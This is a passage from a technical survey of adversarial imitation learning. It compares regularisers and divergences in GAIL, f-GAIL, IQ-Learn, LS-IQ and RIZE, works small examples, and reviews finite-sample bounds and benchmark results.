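*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) quantifies this compromise. If the generator can represent the data and training succeeds, the error in neural distance shrinks like 1/√m with m samples. The corresponding bound for the bounded Lipschitz distance, which compares averages of all sufficiently smooth bounded functions, shrinks only like m^(−1/(d+3)) in d dimensions. With d = 23, halving that bound takes about 67 million times as much data.

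The three-action example shows both sides of the trade-off. Suppose the discriminator can distinguish only the first action from the other two. Even at λ = 0.001, the learner then takes the second and third actions with probability 0.125 each, whereas with an unrestricted discriminator it almost never took the third. But the expert takes the second action four times as often as the third, and the learner cannot learn that ratio from the restricted discriminator.

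### Bounds based on the size of the reward class

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extended this kind of analysis to imitation. They measure the distance between two policies by the largest difference in average reward under any reward in a class R:

d_R(π,π′) = sup over r in R of ( E_π[r] − E_π′[r] ).

Here E_π is the long-run average per step, with no discounting. The class is symmetric, so it contains −r whenever it contains r.

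The core of the argument is short. Let e be the largest error, over all rewards in R, in estimating the expert's average reward from the recordings. Suppose the learned policy π̂ comes within ε of the smallest possible distance to the recordings. If the expert's policy is among those the learner may choose, then

true distance of π̂ from the expert ≤ distance of π̂ from the recordings + e
≤ distance of the expert from the recordings + ε + e
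≤ 2e + ε.

To bound e, Chen and colleagues assume that no reward exceeds B in absolute value and that the expert's state-action pairs form a stationary process in which the dependence between pairs decays exponentially with the time between them. Neighbouring pairs in a trajectory depend on each other, so n trajectories of length T contain less information than nT independent pairs. The proof cuts each trajectory into blocks and treats alternate blocks as nearly independent. The effective number of pairs is then M = nT/ζ, where ζ depends on how quickly the dependence decays and grows only as a power of log T.

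With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's distance from the expert exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most a constant times

B √( log N(R) / M ) + B √( log(1/δ) / M ),

plus ε. N(R) is the covering number of the class, the smallest number of functions such that every reward in R lies within 1/√M of one of them everywhere.

For rewards built from q fixed features, log N(R) grows roughly in proportion to q. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the taxi model, with 22 features, would need about 2,200 effective pairs for an error of 0.1. For networks with L layers of width d and normalised weights, d²L takes the place of q. With three layers of width 100, d²L is 30,000, so the same error would require about three million pairs.

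The theorem restricts the reward to R. If R is convex, this corresponds in Ho and Ermon's terms to a penalty that is zero inside R and infinite outside. Unlike GAIL, the theorem uses no logarithmic loss and no ψ that depends on the data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, as with linear costs, two quite different policies can have a distance near zero if R is too small.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, made this trade-off explicit in a bound on the difference in true expected return. Their bound is

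( ‖r‖_D / (1−γ) ) × ( approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error ).

The approximation error is the distance from the recordings to the closest allowed policy. The estimation error depends on the Rademacher complexity of the discriminator class, which measures how well its functions can fit random labels of +1 and −1. If the class contains every function with values between −1 and 1, and no pair occurs twice, the class can fit any set of labels perfectly. The complexity is then always 1, so adding recordings doesn't improve the bound.

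The factor ‖r‖_D is the smallest sum of absolute weights needed to write the true reward, up to a constant, as a linear combination of discriminators from the class. A richer class lowers this factor but raises the estimation error. A class of constant functions has no estimation error, but it cannot distinguish any policies. The bound then gives no guarantee unless the true reward is constant, because constants cannot combine to give any other reward.

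A newer result replaces some of these worst-case terms with the variance of the expert's return. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analysed an algorithm that also learns a model of the environment. They assume that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, and that the true reward and transition probabilities belong to the classes the algorithm searches. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of demonstrations it needs for an imitation gap of ε is

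σ² log N(R) / ε² + log N(R) / ε,

where σ² is the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in R. If R contains only one reward, the task is ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations. For cloning, the size of the policy class takes the place of N(R), so a simple reward and a complicated policy favour adversarial imitation.

The comparison can reverse when the expert is deterministic but the environment is random. The bound for cloning then grows only as 1/ε, because cloning only has to match the actions. Adversarial imitation must also estimate how often the expert reaches each state, and those estimates vary with the random transitions in the demonstrations. Li and colleagues' lower bound on the number of demonstrations contains the term σ²/ε² but not the factor log N(R), so the size of the reward class may matter less than the upper bound suggests.

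None of these three imitation bounds uses GAIL's ψ. In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues wrote in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* that the finite-sample benefits of reward and policy regularisation "remain underexplored". They obtain faster rates from the curvature of a quadratic penalty that, unlike GAIL's, also applies to the state-action pairs the learner visits.

### Networks and training schedules as regularisers

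A neural network can limit overfitting in a way that its parameter count doesn't measure. If its output changes gradually with its input, it gives an unrecorded action a cost similar to that of a nearby recorded one, whereas the ideal classifier gives the unrecorded action D = 1. Taking one discriminator step per round, as GAIL does, can also help. The whole HalfCheetah run included only 500 such steps.

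The experiments by Orsini and colleagues are consistent with both effects. A discriminator with a single hidden layer gave the best results on every task. The layer's width mattered little with demonstrations from programs unless the layer was very narrow, but narrower layers did significantly better with human demonstrations. Without an explicit regulariser, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 10⁻⁶, at least 100 times lower than the best rate for the policy.

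Orsini and colleagues suspect that such a low rate acts as a regulariser. A low rate also helped two methods that change only the discriminator's loss, while methods that constrain the discriminator network itself were much less sensitive to the rate. On the four easiest tasks, agents performed very well without any explicit regulariser. The size of the policy network made little difference, so there is less evidence that a small policy network prevents memorisation.

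These results mix the effects of overfitting with those of learning speed. The score was the average return over all of training, so it depended on how fast the policy improved as well as how good it was at the end. A discriminator that is too accurate can slow the learner down even when the data are plentiful, because its costs become nearly flat.

Other attempts to vary the discriminator found smaller effects. Xu and colleagues saw no significant change in GAIL's performance when they removed layers, despite what their bound suggests. A moderate penalty on the discriminator's gradient did help. Chen and colleagues used a reward with fixed random features and found similar performance with one reward update per round and with ten. But they had 500 demonstrations per task, so there was probably little overfitting for a slower schedule to prevent.

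A discriminator with near-chance accuracy also doesn't prove that the learner imitates well. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) reports a GAIL run on a table game in which players use a peg to hit a ball. The discriminator's accuracy was only 55–60% and its loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 expected from guessing, yet the learner played poorly. When the researchers varied only the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator consistently rated shorter distances as more expert-like, so it had learned something useful that the policy failed to exploit. The expert's and learner's actions also had different scales, so the discriminator may have distinguished them by scale rather than by quality of play.

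## Which other imitation methods come from other penalties?

Ho and Ermon's theorem holds for any closed, proper convex penalty, so each choice of ψ defines an imitation method. Overfitting depends mostly on the cost that a penalty allows for a state-action pair that the learner visits but the recordings lack. GAIL gives every such pair the highest cost available, however close it lies to recorded behaviour. Some other choices of ψ tie the pair's cost to the costs of recorded pairs, and others penalise it even more heavily than GAIL does.

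### Fixed sets of costs

A penalty that is zero inside a set C and infinite outside it makes the learner pay for the mismatch on the worst cost in C:

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = sup over c in C of ( E_π[c] − E_π_E[c] ).

Ho and Ermon show that the two linear-cost methods they tested in 2016 have this form once an entropy term is added. Both use costs of the form Σ θᵢ fᵢ(s,a), where the features fᵢ are fixed and the weights θᵢ vary.

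Feature expectation matching (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) limits the length of the weight vector to 1. If d is the vector of differences between the learner's and the expert's expected feature totals, the worst weights are d/‖d‖, and ψ* is ‖d‖. The game-theoretic method of Syed and Schapire (2007) instead requires non-negative weights that sum to 1. A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, so the worst cost puts all the weight on the feature with the largest entry in d.

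Suppose the cleaning robot has two features, "is in the hall" and "switches rooms". A robot that acts at random exceeds the expert's totals by 0.10 and 0.20. Feature matching gives the features weights of 0.45 and 0.89, and the mismatch is 0.22. The game-theoretic method puts all its weight on switching, and the mismatch is 0.20. Both methods compute the weights and the mismatch with a formula, so neither needs to train a classifier.

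With either method, the features of an unrecorded pair determine its cost. The single recording of the robot's expert never included staying in the hall, so an unrestricted cost for that pair rose without limit. With these methods, its cost is the weight on being in the hall, and the recording helps determine that weight because it shows the expert in the hall and then leaving.

The game-theoretic set usually contains no constant cost, so a perfect match need not give the lowest ψ*. A robot that never leaves the kitchen has less of both features than the expert, and its ψ* is −0.4, compared with 0 for a perfect copy. Minimising ψ* can therefore produce a learner that outperforms the expert if both features really are undesirable, but it fails as a way to imitate the expert.

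Feature matching can fail too. If "switches rooms" is the only feature, the expert's total is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. A robot that leaves the kitchen two times out of three and never leaves the hall has the same total, so ψ* is zero, but it spends twice as much discounted time in the hall as the expert does. Ho and Ermon attribute such failures to the IRL step implicit in these methods, which must encode the expert's behaviour as a cost in C. If no cost in C explains that behaviour well, a policy learned from the encoding will not reproduce it.

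In return, the small set makes sampling errors much smaller. If a single decision has 1,000 equally likely actions, 50 independent demonstrations contain at most 50 different ones, so the absolute differences between recorded and true frequencies sum to at least 1.9, out of a maximum of 2. This sum is the conjugate when the set contains all costs between −1 and 1. If each action instead has a feature vector of length at most 1, the typical error in the average vector is at most 1/√50, or about 0.14, however many actions there are.

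### Smooth costs

A set of allowed costs can also link neighbouring state-action pairs without hand-chosen features. A cost is K-Lipschitz if its values at two points never differ by more than K times the distance between them. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) lists the conjugate for the set of K-Lipschitz costs as K times the Wasserstein distance, with both occupancy measures rescaled to sum to 1. Without rescaling, recordings that stop early could make the totals differ, and any difference would make the conjugate infinite because the set includes every constant cost.

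Suppose the expert picks a torque uniformly between 0 and 1, and four demonstrations happen to have the values 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

| Learner | Jensen–Shannon divergence from the recordings | Wasserstein distance from the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Replays the four values | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1, like the expert | 1.39 (the maximum) | 0.06 |
| Uniform between 0 and 2 | 1.39 (the maximum) | 0.51 |

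The expert's own policy is much closer to the data than the wider one in Wasserstein distance, but not in Jensen–Shannon divergence. Replaying the data still gives the lowest Wasserstein distance, so the entropy term is needed as well as a smooth cost. In a single decision with entropy weight λ, the learner's probability density is proportional to exp(−c/λ). At a distance x from a recorded torque, the density is at least exp(−Kx/λ) times its value at that torque. With K = 10, λ = 1 and x = 0.05, this factor is 0.61. With λ = 0.001, it is e^(−500), and the learner may in effect replay the recordings.

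In high dimensions, the set of Lipschitz rewards is still very large, and the distance between a distribution and a sample from it shrinks slowly with sample size, as Arora and colleagues found for GANs. Requiring the reward to be smooth therefore loses less accuracy than restricting it to a short list of features, but it also reduces sampling error less.

### From classification losses to divergences

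GAIL's own penalty came from the logistic loss, and other losses give other penalties. In Ho and Ermon's construction, each convex, strictly decreasing loss φ gives a penalty whose conjugate is minus the smallest loss a classifier can achieve. With z for the classifier's score and t for the ratio ρ_π/ρ_E, the conjugate becomes

ψ* = Σ ρ_E f(t), with f(t) = sup over z of [ −t φ(z) − φ(−z) ].

For each z, the expression in brackets is a straight line in t. The supremum of straight lines is convex, so f is convex. A sum of this form is an f-divergence if f(1) = 0, which we can ensure by subtracting a constant.

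The exponential loss φ(z) = e^(−z) is a simple example. The best score is ½ log t, so f(t) = −2√t. Adding 2 to the sum gives Σ (√ρ_π − √ρ_E)², the squared Hellinger distance. The cost is c = −e^(−z), and the penalty is the expert's average of −c − 1/c, with only negative costs allowed. Like GAIL's penalty, it rises without limit as the cost approaches zero.

The best cost for any differentiable f is the derivative f′(t), because ψ* grows at that rate when the learner visits a pair more often. Garg and colleagues tabulate the corresponding rewards, which the table below converts to costs. Its last column applies each divergence to the earlier three-action example, with recorded frequencies of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, expert probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and λ = 1.

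| Divergence | f(t) | Best cost f′(t) | Extra cost of an unrecorded pair over a matched one | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon (GAIL) | t log t − (t+1) log((t+1)/2) | log(2t/(t+1)) | 0.69 | 0.48, 0.33, 0.19 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 1 − 1/√t | 1 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 |
| Kullback–Leibler, expert from learner | −log t | −1/t | 1 | 0.55, 0.31, 0.14 |
| Kullback–Leibler, learner from expert | t log t | 1 + log t | ∞ | 0.63, 0.37, 0 |
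| Pearson chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 2(t − 1) | ∞ | 0.68, 0.32, 0 |

The scale of each divergence is a convention, so small differences between the policies mean little, but probabilities of exactly zero do matter. If the extra cost is infinite, the learner never takes an unrecorded action, however large the entropy weight λ. With a finite extra cost e₀, the probability of such an action shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−e₀/λ) as λ falls, which is the rapid decline already calculated for GAIL.

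No choice of f removes this problem, because an f-divergence is a sum of separate terms, one for each state-action pair. Recorded data about one pair therefore never affects the cost of another. Information can be shared between pairs only through the network that represents the cost.

### Learning the divergence

Different divergences produce different learners, and the divergence itself can be learned from data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *f-GAIL*, train a network for the divergence alongside the classifier and the policy. The classifier and the divergence network together maximise the measured mismatch, and the policy minimises it.

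The divergence network represents the convex conjugate f* of a function of one variable. Non-negative weights and suitable activation functions keep the network's output convex in its input. The condition f(1) = 0 requires the minimum of f*(u) − u to be zero. After each update, the algorithm estimates this minimum, δ, by gradient descent and replaces f*(u) with f*(u − δ/2) − δ/2 to bring it to zero.

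These two conditions do not fix the scale of f. If f satisfies them, so does 10f, and its divergence is ten times as large. The largest divergence in the family is therefore infinite unless the learner matches the recordings exactly, just as with a constant ψ. In theory, learning the divergence weakens the regularisation of the cost, although in practice the size of the network and the number of gradient steps keep the divergence finite.

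Zhang and colleagues compared f-GAIL with GAIL, behavioural cloning, AIRL and RKL-VIM. The last two minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner from the expert. The table gives average returns with the smallest dataset for each MuJoCo task. Each trajectory had about 50 state-action pairs, as in the 2016 tests.

| Task and number of demonstrations | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | RKL-VIM | f-GAIL |
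|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 4 | 4501 | 2211 | 4047 | 2276 | 3194 | 4481 |
| Hopper, 4 | 3593 | 3129 | 1413 | 2328 | 1200 | 2996 |
| Walker, 4 | 5657 | 848 | 2728 | 1327 | 3577 | 4448 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 10400 | 5391 | 7268 | 7034 | 5772 | 9180 |
| Reacher, 4 | −4.5 | −31.3 | −33.0 | −17.4 | −20.7 | −16.7 |

f-GAIL was the best method in most comparisons, though not in all of them, as the paper claims. Cloning did better on Hopper with four demonstrations, and AIRL did slightly better on HalfCheetah with 25.

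GAIL also scores much lower here than it did in 2016 on some tasks. In 2016 it matched the expert on Hopper with four demonstrations, reaching a return of 3,614 after collecting 25 million state-action pairs, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave each adversarial method one million. Part of f-GAIL's lead may therefore come from learning faster rather than overfitting less.

The size of the divergence network also affected performance. On Reacher, the average return rose from −22.8 with one layer to −10.6 with four, then fell to −15.8 with seven. The pattern was the same on HalfCheetah, and Zhang and colleagues report consistent results on other tasks, although size made no difference on the simple CartPole task. A moderate limit on the divergence may therefore be useful.

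### IQ-Learn: a squared penalty on the expert's data

GAIL and f-GAIL need a separate network for the cost. Garg and colleagues avoid this by working with Q, the cost of an action plus the best achievable cost afterwards, entropy included. The equations for Q also work in reverse. Any function Q determines a value function V and a policy π_Q through the earlier formulas, together with a cost  c_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)],  for which π_Q is the optimal policy. A search over Q therefore covers every cost, and the best policy for each cost comes with it. The game between two players becomes a maximisation over one function,

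E[V(s₀)] − Σ ρ_E c_Q − ψ(c_Q).

The usual penalty is ψ(c) = β Σ ρ_E c², where β sets its strength. For a single pair, the conjugate maximises (ρ_π − ρ_E)c − βρ_E c², so

c = (ρ_π − ρ_E) / (2βρ_E) and ψ* = Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E)² / (4βρ_E).

The sum is the Pearson chi-squared divergence divided by 4β. With β = 1, it equals the approximation found earlier for GAIL's ψ* near a perfect match, so the two methods penalise small errors on recorded pairs almost equally.

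They differ on unrecorded pairs. The squared penalty on expert data gives these pairs zero weight, as GAIL's penalty does, but unlike GAIL's it lets their cost rise without limit, so the ideal learner never visits them. In the three-action example with β = λ = 1, the policy's probabilities are 0.60, 0.40 and 0. On unrecorded pairs, the squared penalty therefore has no more effect than a constant ψ.

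The objective maximised over Q is concave where every recorded pair has a cost of at least −1/(2β). Below that limit, lowering the cost on expert data makes the objective worse instead of better, and the concavity argument fails. The formula for c shows that the optimal cost never falls below the limit, but costs can fall below it during training.

### The offline version and behavioural cloning

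IQ-Learn can also train from recordings alone, without interaction with the environment. For a valid occupancy measure, the average of V(s₀) equals Σ ρ_E (V(s) − γE[V(s′)]). Substituting this and using the recorded next states gives the offline objective,

Σ ρ_E log π_Q(a|s) − β Σ ρ_E c_Q².

The first term is the log-likelihood of the recorded actions, which behavioural cloning maximises. This method differs from cloning only in its penalty on the cost, and Garg and colleagues note that it resembles regularised cloning.

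The substitution is exact only for the expert's true occupancy measure. On a finite recording, it removes the luck terms. In the sticky-door example, an unrestricted cost could exploit those terms without limit. Garg and colleagues introduced the substitution after they saw overfitting when V was estimated only at the starting states. They do not analyse the cause of this overfitting, but the luck terms are a plausible one.

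A similar substitution stabilised training with interaction. There, half of the sampled transitions came from the expert and half from the learner's past experience.

### How IQ-Learn performed

The next table gives Garg and colleagues' average returns after training on one expert trajectory. DAC is an adversarial method that reuses old experience. ValueDICE also learns a Q-function but trains it against the policy.

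| Task | Expert | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3533 | 3253 | 3305 | 3312 | 3546 |
| HalfCheetah | 5098 | 3080 | 4081 | 3836 | 5077 |
| Walker | 5275 | 4014 | 4108 | 3843 | 5134 |
| Ant | 4700 | 2299 | 1438 | 1806 | 4363 |
| Humanoid | 5313 | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5227 |

IQ-Learn came close to the expert on every task and was the only method that learned to walk well on Humanoid. It also learned to play Atari video games from images. With 20 demonstrations, it matched the expert on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout, while GAIL remained close to random play after a million steps.

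The chi-squared penalty is probably not the reason for such large differences, because IQ-Learn also reuses old experience, has no separate discriminator and avoids adversarial training. Garg and colleagues compared divergences more directly on LunarLander, a small spacecraft-landing task, by changing only the divergence. With one demonstration, no interaction and ten runs per setting, the Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger and chi-squared versions performed about equally well, and the Kullback–Leibler version did worse.

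The learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards on Hopper. In theory, though, the optimal cost is zero everywhere once the learner matches the expert exactly, so any information in the cost comes from the mismatch caused by the entropy term or incomplete training. Garg and colleagues also caution that the rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they do not easily transfer to a changed environment.

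### LS-IQ: a penalty on both sources of data

The continuous-control results above probably came from a different penalty than the one in the derivation. According to Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, penalising rewards only on expert data made training unstable in continuous action spaces, so the IQ-Learn implementation also penalised them on the learner's data. They analysed this version, in which the penalty is

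ψ(c) = (β/2) Σ (ρ_E + ρ_π) c².

For each pair, the best cost now maximises (ρ_π − ρ_E)c − (β/2)(ρ_E + ρ_π)c², which gives

c = (1/β) (ρ_π − ρ_E) / (ρ_π + ρ_E).

The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the cost lies between −1/β and 1/β. With both measures rescaled to sum to 1, inserting this cost gives the mismatch

(1/(2β)) Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E)² / (ρ_π + ρ_E).

This is 1/β times the chi-squared divergence between the expert's distribution and an equal mixture of the expert's and the learner's. No term of the sum exceeds ρ_π + ρ_E, so the sum is at most 2. The divergence is therefore at most 1 and the mismatch at most 1/β. Al-Hafez and colleagues state a bound of ½ for the divergence, but that bound applies to a rescaled version, and only when β = 1.

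Unlike the penalty on expert data alone, this one always keeps the cost of an unrecorded pair finite. But any such pair that the learner visits has a cost of exactly 1/β, however far it is from the data, so the cost function generalises no better than GAIL's.

### Fixed targets

The method's full name, Least Squares Inverse Q-Learning, comes from another way to write the same objective. Completing the square turns it into

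1/β − (β/2) Σ [ ρ_E (c + 1/β)² + ρ_π (c − 1/β)² ].

Maximising this over costs is a regression with two fixed targets, −1/β for the expert's pairs and 1/β for the learner's. A pair that appears in both sources gets the weighted average of the targets, which is the formula for c above. In terms of rewards, the targets are 1/β for expert pairs and −1/β for learner pairs. An older method, SQIL, used fixed rewards of 1 and 0 without deriving them from an adversarial game.

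Fixed targets also give Q a known range. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the rewards are 2 and −2, so total discounted rewards lie between −200 and 200. LS-IQ clips its estimates to this range. For expert data, it also sets the target for Q to the maximum of 200 instead of estimating what follows each action. Al-Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that setting this target biases the objective towards expert data and that they justify it only by intuition.

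LS-IQ also uses the range to handle episodes that end early, such as when a simulated body falls. IQ-Learn gives the state after the end a value of zero. LS-IQ treats it as a state that lasts forever and collects the fixed reward for its source (expert or learner), so a fall by the learner has a value of −200. In tests on Humanoid with clipping but without this treatment, the learned values of such transitions were only −2 to −6, and some training runs failed.

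### The extra term in the policy update

Ordinary reinforcement learning on c gives the wrong policy here, because the penalty includes the learner's own visits. The policy has to minimise

−λH(π) + Σ ρ_π ( c − (β/2) c² ).

For a pair that only the learner visits, c is 1/β and the correct cost is 1/(2β). For a pair that only the expert visits, c is −1/β and the correct cost is −3/(2β). LS-IQ can account for the difference by training another network to predict the discounted sum of future squared costs.

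In the three-action example with β = λ = 1, the correct update leads to the policy 0.46, 0.32 and 0.22. Without the extra term, training converges to the policy 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. This is closer to the expert's policy because the uncorrected cost more strongly discourages the third action, which the expert rarely takes. As with the other penalties, which policy is better depends on how random the expert is.

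The correction made little difference in Al-Hafez and colleagues' experiments either, while the fixed targets for Q improved performance considerably. The experiments used ten training runs per setting and five demonstrations (100 for Atlas, a simulated humanoid robot with ten active joints). Basic IQ-Learn did poorly on Atlas, Walker and Hopper, where falls end an episode early. This suggests it handled the ends of episodes badly, which is a separate problem from overfitting.

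In the main comparison, with 1, 5, 10 or 25 demonstrations and five runs each, LS-IQ matched or outperformed GAIL, SQIL, IQ-Learn and VAIL, a variant of GAIL that limits the information available to the discriminator. Al-Hafez and colleagues tuned LS-IQ's penalty and entropy weights for each task but kept the other methods' originally proposed settings on the familiar tasks, so the comparison may favour LS-IQ somewhat.

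LS-IQ's advantage was clearest when the demonstrations contained states but no actions. In that case, it trained a second model on the learner's experience to infer which action leads from one state to the next, and used it to fill in the expert's missing actions. Its returns were similar to those it achieved with recorded actions. IQ-Learn instead used actions from the learner's current policy, and its basic form did not converge on any task.

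### RIZE: targets that move

Fixed targets are the same for every task. Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, let them change during training. Written with costs, their penalty is

(β/2) Σ [ ρ_E (c − b_E)² + ρ_π (c − b_L)² ],

where the target b_E gradually follows the average cost on expert data and b_L the average on learner data. They argue that this keeps every reward between the two targets. However, their proof minimises the penalty alone and leaves out the rest of the objective. With all terms included, the best cost is

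(ρ_E b_E + ρ_π b_L) / (ρ_E + ρ_π) + (1/β) (ρ_π − ρ_E) / (ρ_π + ρ_E),

so it can lie outside the targets by up to 1/β.

This overshoot matters because the targets move towards the costs. If the learner and the expert share no pairs, the expert's cost is b_E − 1/β. The target b_E then moves down towards that cost, which lowers the cost again, so neither converges. Once the targets have fully adapted, the penalty measures only the variance of the cost within each source. A cost that takes one value on all expert data and another on all learner data has no such variance, so the gap between the two values can grow without limit.

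If the two sources overlap, the gap between the targets settles at 2χ²/(β(1 − χ²)), where χ² is the divergence between the expert and the mixture from LS-IQ. The gap is 2/β when χ² is 0.5 and 18/β when it is 0.9. Fully adaptive targets therefore leave rewards unbounded where overfitting is worst, which is in continuous spaces where an unrestricted cost can perfectly separate the learner from the recordings.

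Karimi and Ebadzadeh found that the learner's target had to change very slowly, because faster changes destabilised training. On three of their four tasks, it barely moved from its initial value. The expert's target could be learned faster and from different initial values without this problem.

They tested RIZE on HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Humanoid with three and ten demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. IQ-Learn was the only competitive alternative overall, and only RIZE reached the expert's level on Humanoid, even with three demonstrations. However, the main comparison includes only the best 25% of episode returns across five runs, which leaves out unsuccessful episodes. IQ-Learn's poor result on Humanoid also conflicts with Garg and colleagues' own experiment, in which it achieved 98% of the expert's return from one demonstration. Differences in settings or implementation can evidently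 matter as much as the choice of penalty.

RIZE also has the learner predict the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. In the most direct test of the targets, on Ant with three demonstrations, moving both the expert's and the learner's targets worked better than moving one and fixing the other at zero. Moving only the expert's target worked better than moving only the learner's, but performance declined over time in both cases.

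On Ant, raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.6 slowed learning, and raising the entropy weight from 0.05 to 0.5 made learning unstable and could make the policy collapse. In the idealised game, entropy draws the learner away from copying the recordings exactly, but RIZE trained reliably only with a small entropy weight.

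## What do finite-sample theorems prove?

Experiments that compare penalties usually also differ in networks, tuning and training time, so they rarely show how many demonstrations a penalty saves. Finite-sample theorems address that question directly, but most of them cover methods with no penalty on the cost. Zhou and colleagues obtained faster rates with a squared penalty, but for a different error from the one that most earlier theorems bound.

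### Rates and gaps

Let N be the number of independent expert trajectories, K the number of episodes the learner runs in the environment, and T the horizon, or number of steps per episode. Rewards are not discounted. A finite-sample theorem gives an upper limit on some gap between learner and expert, and the limit shrinks as N and K grow. Ignoring constants, reducing the limit to 0.01 takes 10,000 expert trajectories if it shrinks like 1/√N, but only 100 if it shrinks like 1/N.

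Such rates are comparable only if they apply to the same gap. The imitation gap is the difference in expected return between the expert and the learner, under either the true reward or the worst reward in a class. Some theorems instead bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions. Others bound a penalised gap, which is how much the two players in a penalised game could gain in total if each changed strategy alone. Near a perfect match, the divergence and the penalised gap both behave like the square of a difference in behaviour, so a 1/N rate for either can imply a rate of only 1/√N for the imitation gap.

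### What behavioural cloning achieves

Cloning needs no episodes in the environment, so it sets the standard for what demonstrations alone can do. Suppose the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, the expert is deterministic, and its policy belongs to a finite class Π. Foster and colleagues proved that cloning with the logarithmic loss then has an imitation gap of at most

8 log(2|Π|/δ) / N

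with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05 this is about 85/N, so 850 demonstrations guarantee a gap of 0.1.

The proof avoids compounding errors by comparing whole trajectories. Let q be the probability that the learner and the expert choose different actions at least once in an episode. Both visit the same states until they first disagree, so q is the same whichever of them controls the episode. After a disagreement the learner can lose at most the total reward of 1, so the gap is at most q. Minimising the logarithmic loss is maximum likelihood estimation of the distribution over trajectories, and standard results for that method imply that q shrinks like 1/N.

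The horizon affects the bound only through the total reward and the size of Π. This explains the quadratic growth when the expert's rule may change at every step. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are then |A|^(T|S|) deterministic policies, so log|Π| grows in proportion to T. A reward of up to 1 per step adds another factor of T, making the bound proportional to T²|S|/N. Rajaraman and colleagues had already shown in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that this is the best possible rate without interaction. When the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do, the factor of T from log|Π| disappears. Foster and colleagues tested this on the Walker task and the Atari game BeamRider, with the total reward rescaled to a fixed range, and found that longer episodes did not increase the gap.

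An expert that acts at random is harder to imitate. The bound for cloning is then roughly

√( σ² log(|Π|/δ) / N ),

plus a term that shrinks like 1/N. Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices of action affect its expected return, and it is zero for a deterministic expert.

A choice between two actions shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the expert takes action A with probability either 0.55 or 0.45. In 100 demonstrations, the number of A's has a standard deviation of about 5, so we often can't tell from the data which probability is right. If the reward is 1 for one action and 0 for the other, and we don't know which, then any fixed policy has a gap of at least 0.05 for at least one combination of expert and reward. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many demonstrations.

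Foster and colleagues also proved lower bounds with the same dependence on N, using only two candidate policies and two or three states. These bounds hold for every algorithm, even one that interacts with the environment and queries the expert for actions there. A penalty on the cost function therefore cannot improve these rates for the imitation gap without some further assumption about the task or the expert.

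This is consistent with the 1/N rate that Rajaraman and colleagues obtained for random experts in tabular environments. As Zhou and colleagues point out, that rate bounds the expected gap, which is an average over all the datasets the expert might have produced. When there is only one decision to make, a learner that copies the recorded frequencies takes each action with the right probability on average, so its expected gap is zero. On any one dataset the gap is typically of order 1/√N, but the positive gaps on some datasets cancel the negative gaps on others.

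### Adversarial imitation without a penalty

An adversarial learner searches over rewards instead of policies, and it also has to learn how the environment behaves. Li and colleagues compare the known guarantees with the total reward scaled to at most 1. For OPT-AIL, an algorithm from 2024, they list requirements of about

log|R| / ε² demonstrations and T² d log(|R||Q|) / ε² episodes

for a gap of ε. |R| and |Q| are the numbers of candidate rewards and value functions, or the covering numbers if the classes are infinite. The factor d measures how much exploration the task requires. It is related to the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of observations in which each one can still be a surprise given those before it.

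In each round, the paper's own algorithm, MB-AIL, runs the current policy for one episode and updates the reward to separate the expert from the policies tried so far. It also keeps every transition model that fits the collected data almost as well as the best one. It then chooses the model from this set and the policy that together give the highest predicted return, which leads the learner to explore where the models disagree. The final policy follows one of the K policies, drawn at random for each episode.

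With |P| for the number of candidate transition models, MB-AIL needs about

[ 1 + σ² ( d log|P| + log|R| ) ] / ε²

episodes, plus a term that grows like 1/ε. Here σ² is the largest variance of the total return under any policy and reward the algorithm may consider. In a deterministic environment with deterministic policies, σ² is zero, but the 1/ε² remains. It comes from the player that chooses the reward, whose regret is of order √K because, without a penalty, its objective is a straight line in the reward.

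Li and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the number of interaction episodes, of order σ² (log|P|)² e^(−N) / ε². With ten demonstrations, e^(−N) is about 0.00005, so the bound is informative only for very small datasets.

Interaction with the environment can reduce the number of demonstrations needed, even without a penalty on the reward. In a tabular environment with rewards of up to 1 per step, and a deterministic expert whose rule may change at every step, an adversarial method from 2023 is reported to need about T^(3/2)|S|/ε demonstrations, while cloning needs about T²|S|/ε. At T = 100, the adversarial method needs a tenth as many, ignoring constants.

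In practice the difference can be larger. With 64 expert trajectories on Humanoid, MB-AIL averaged a return of 5,816 over three training runs, close to the expert's 5,885. OPT-AIL scored 2,014, GAIL 1,614 and behavioural cloning 343. The differences on Hopper and Walker were much smaller, and OPT-AIL did slightly better than MB-AIL on Walker.

### Penalties on both players

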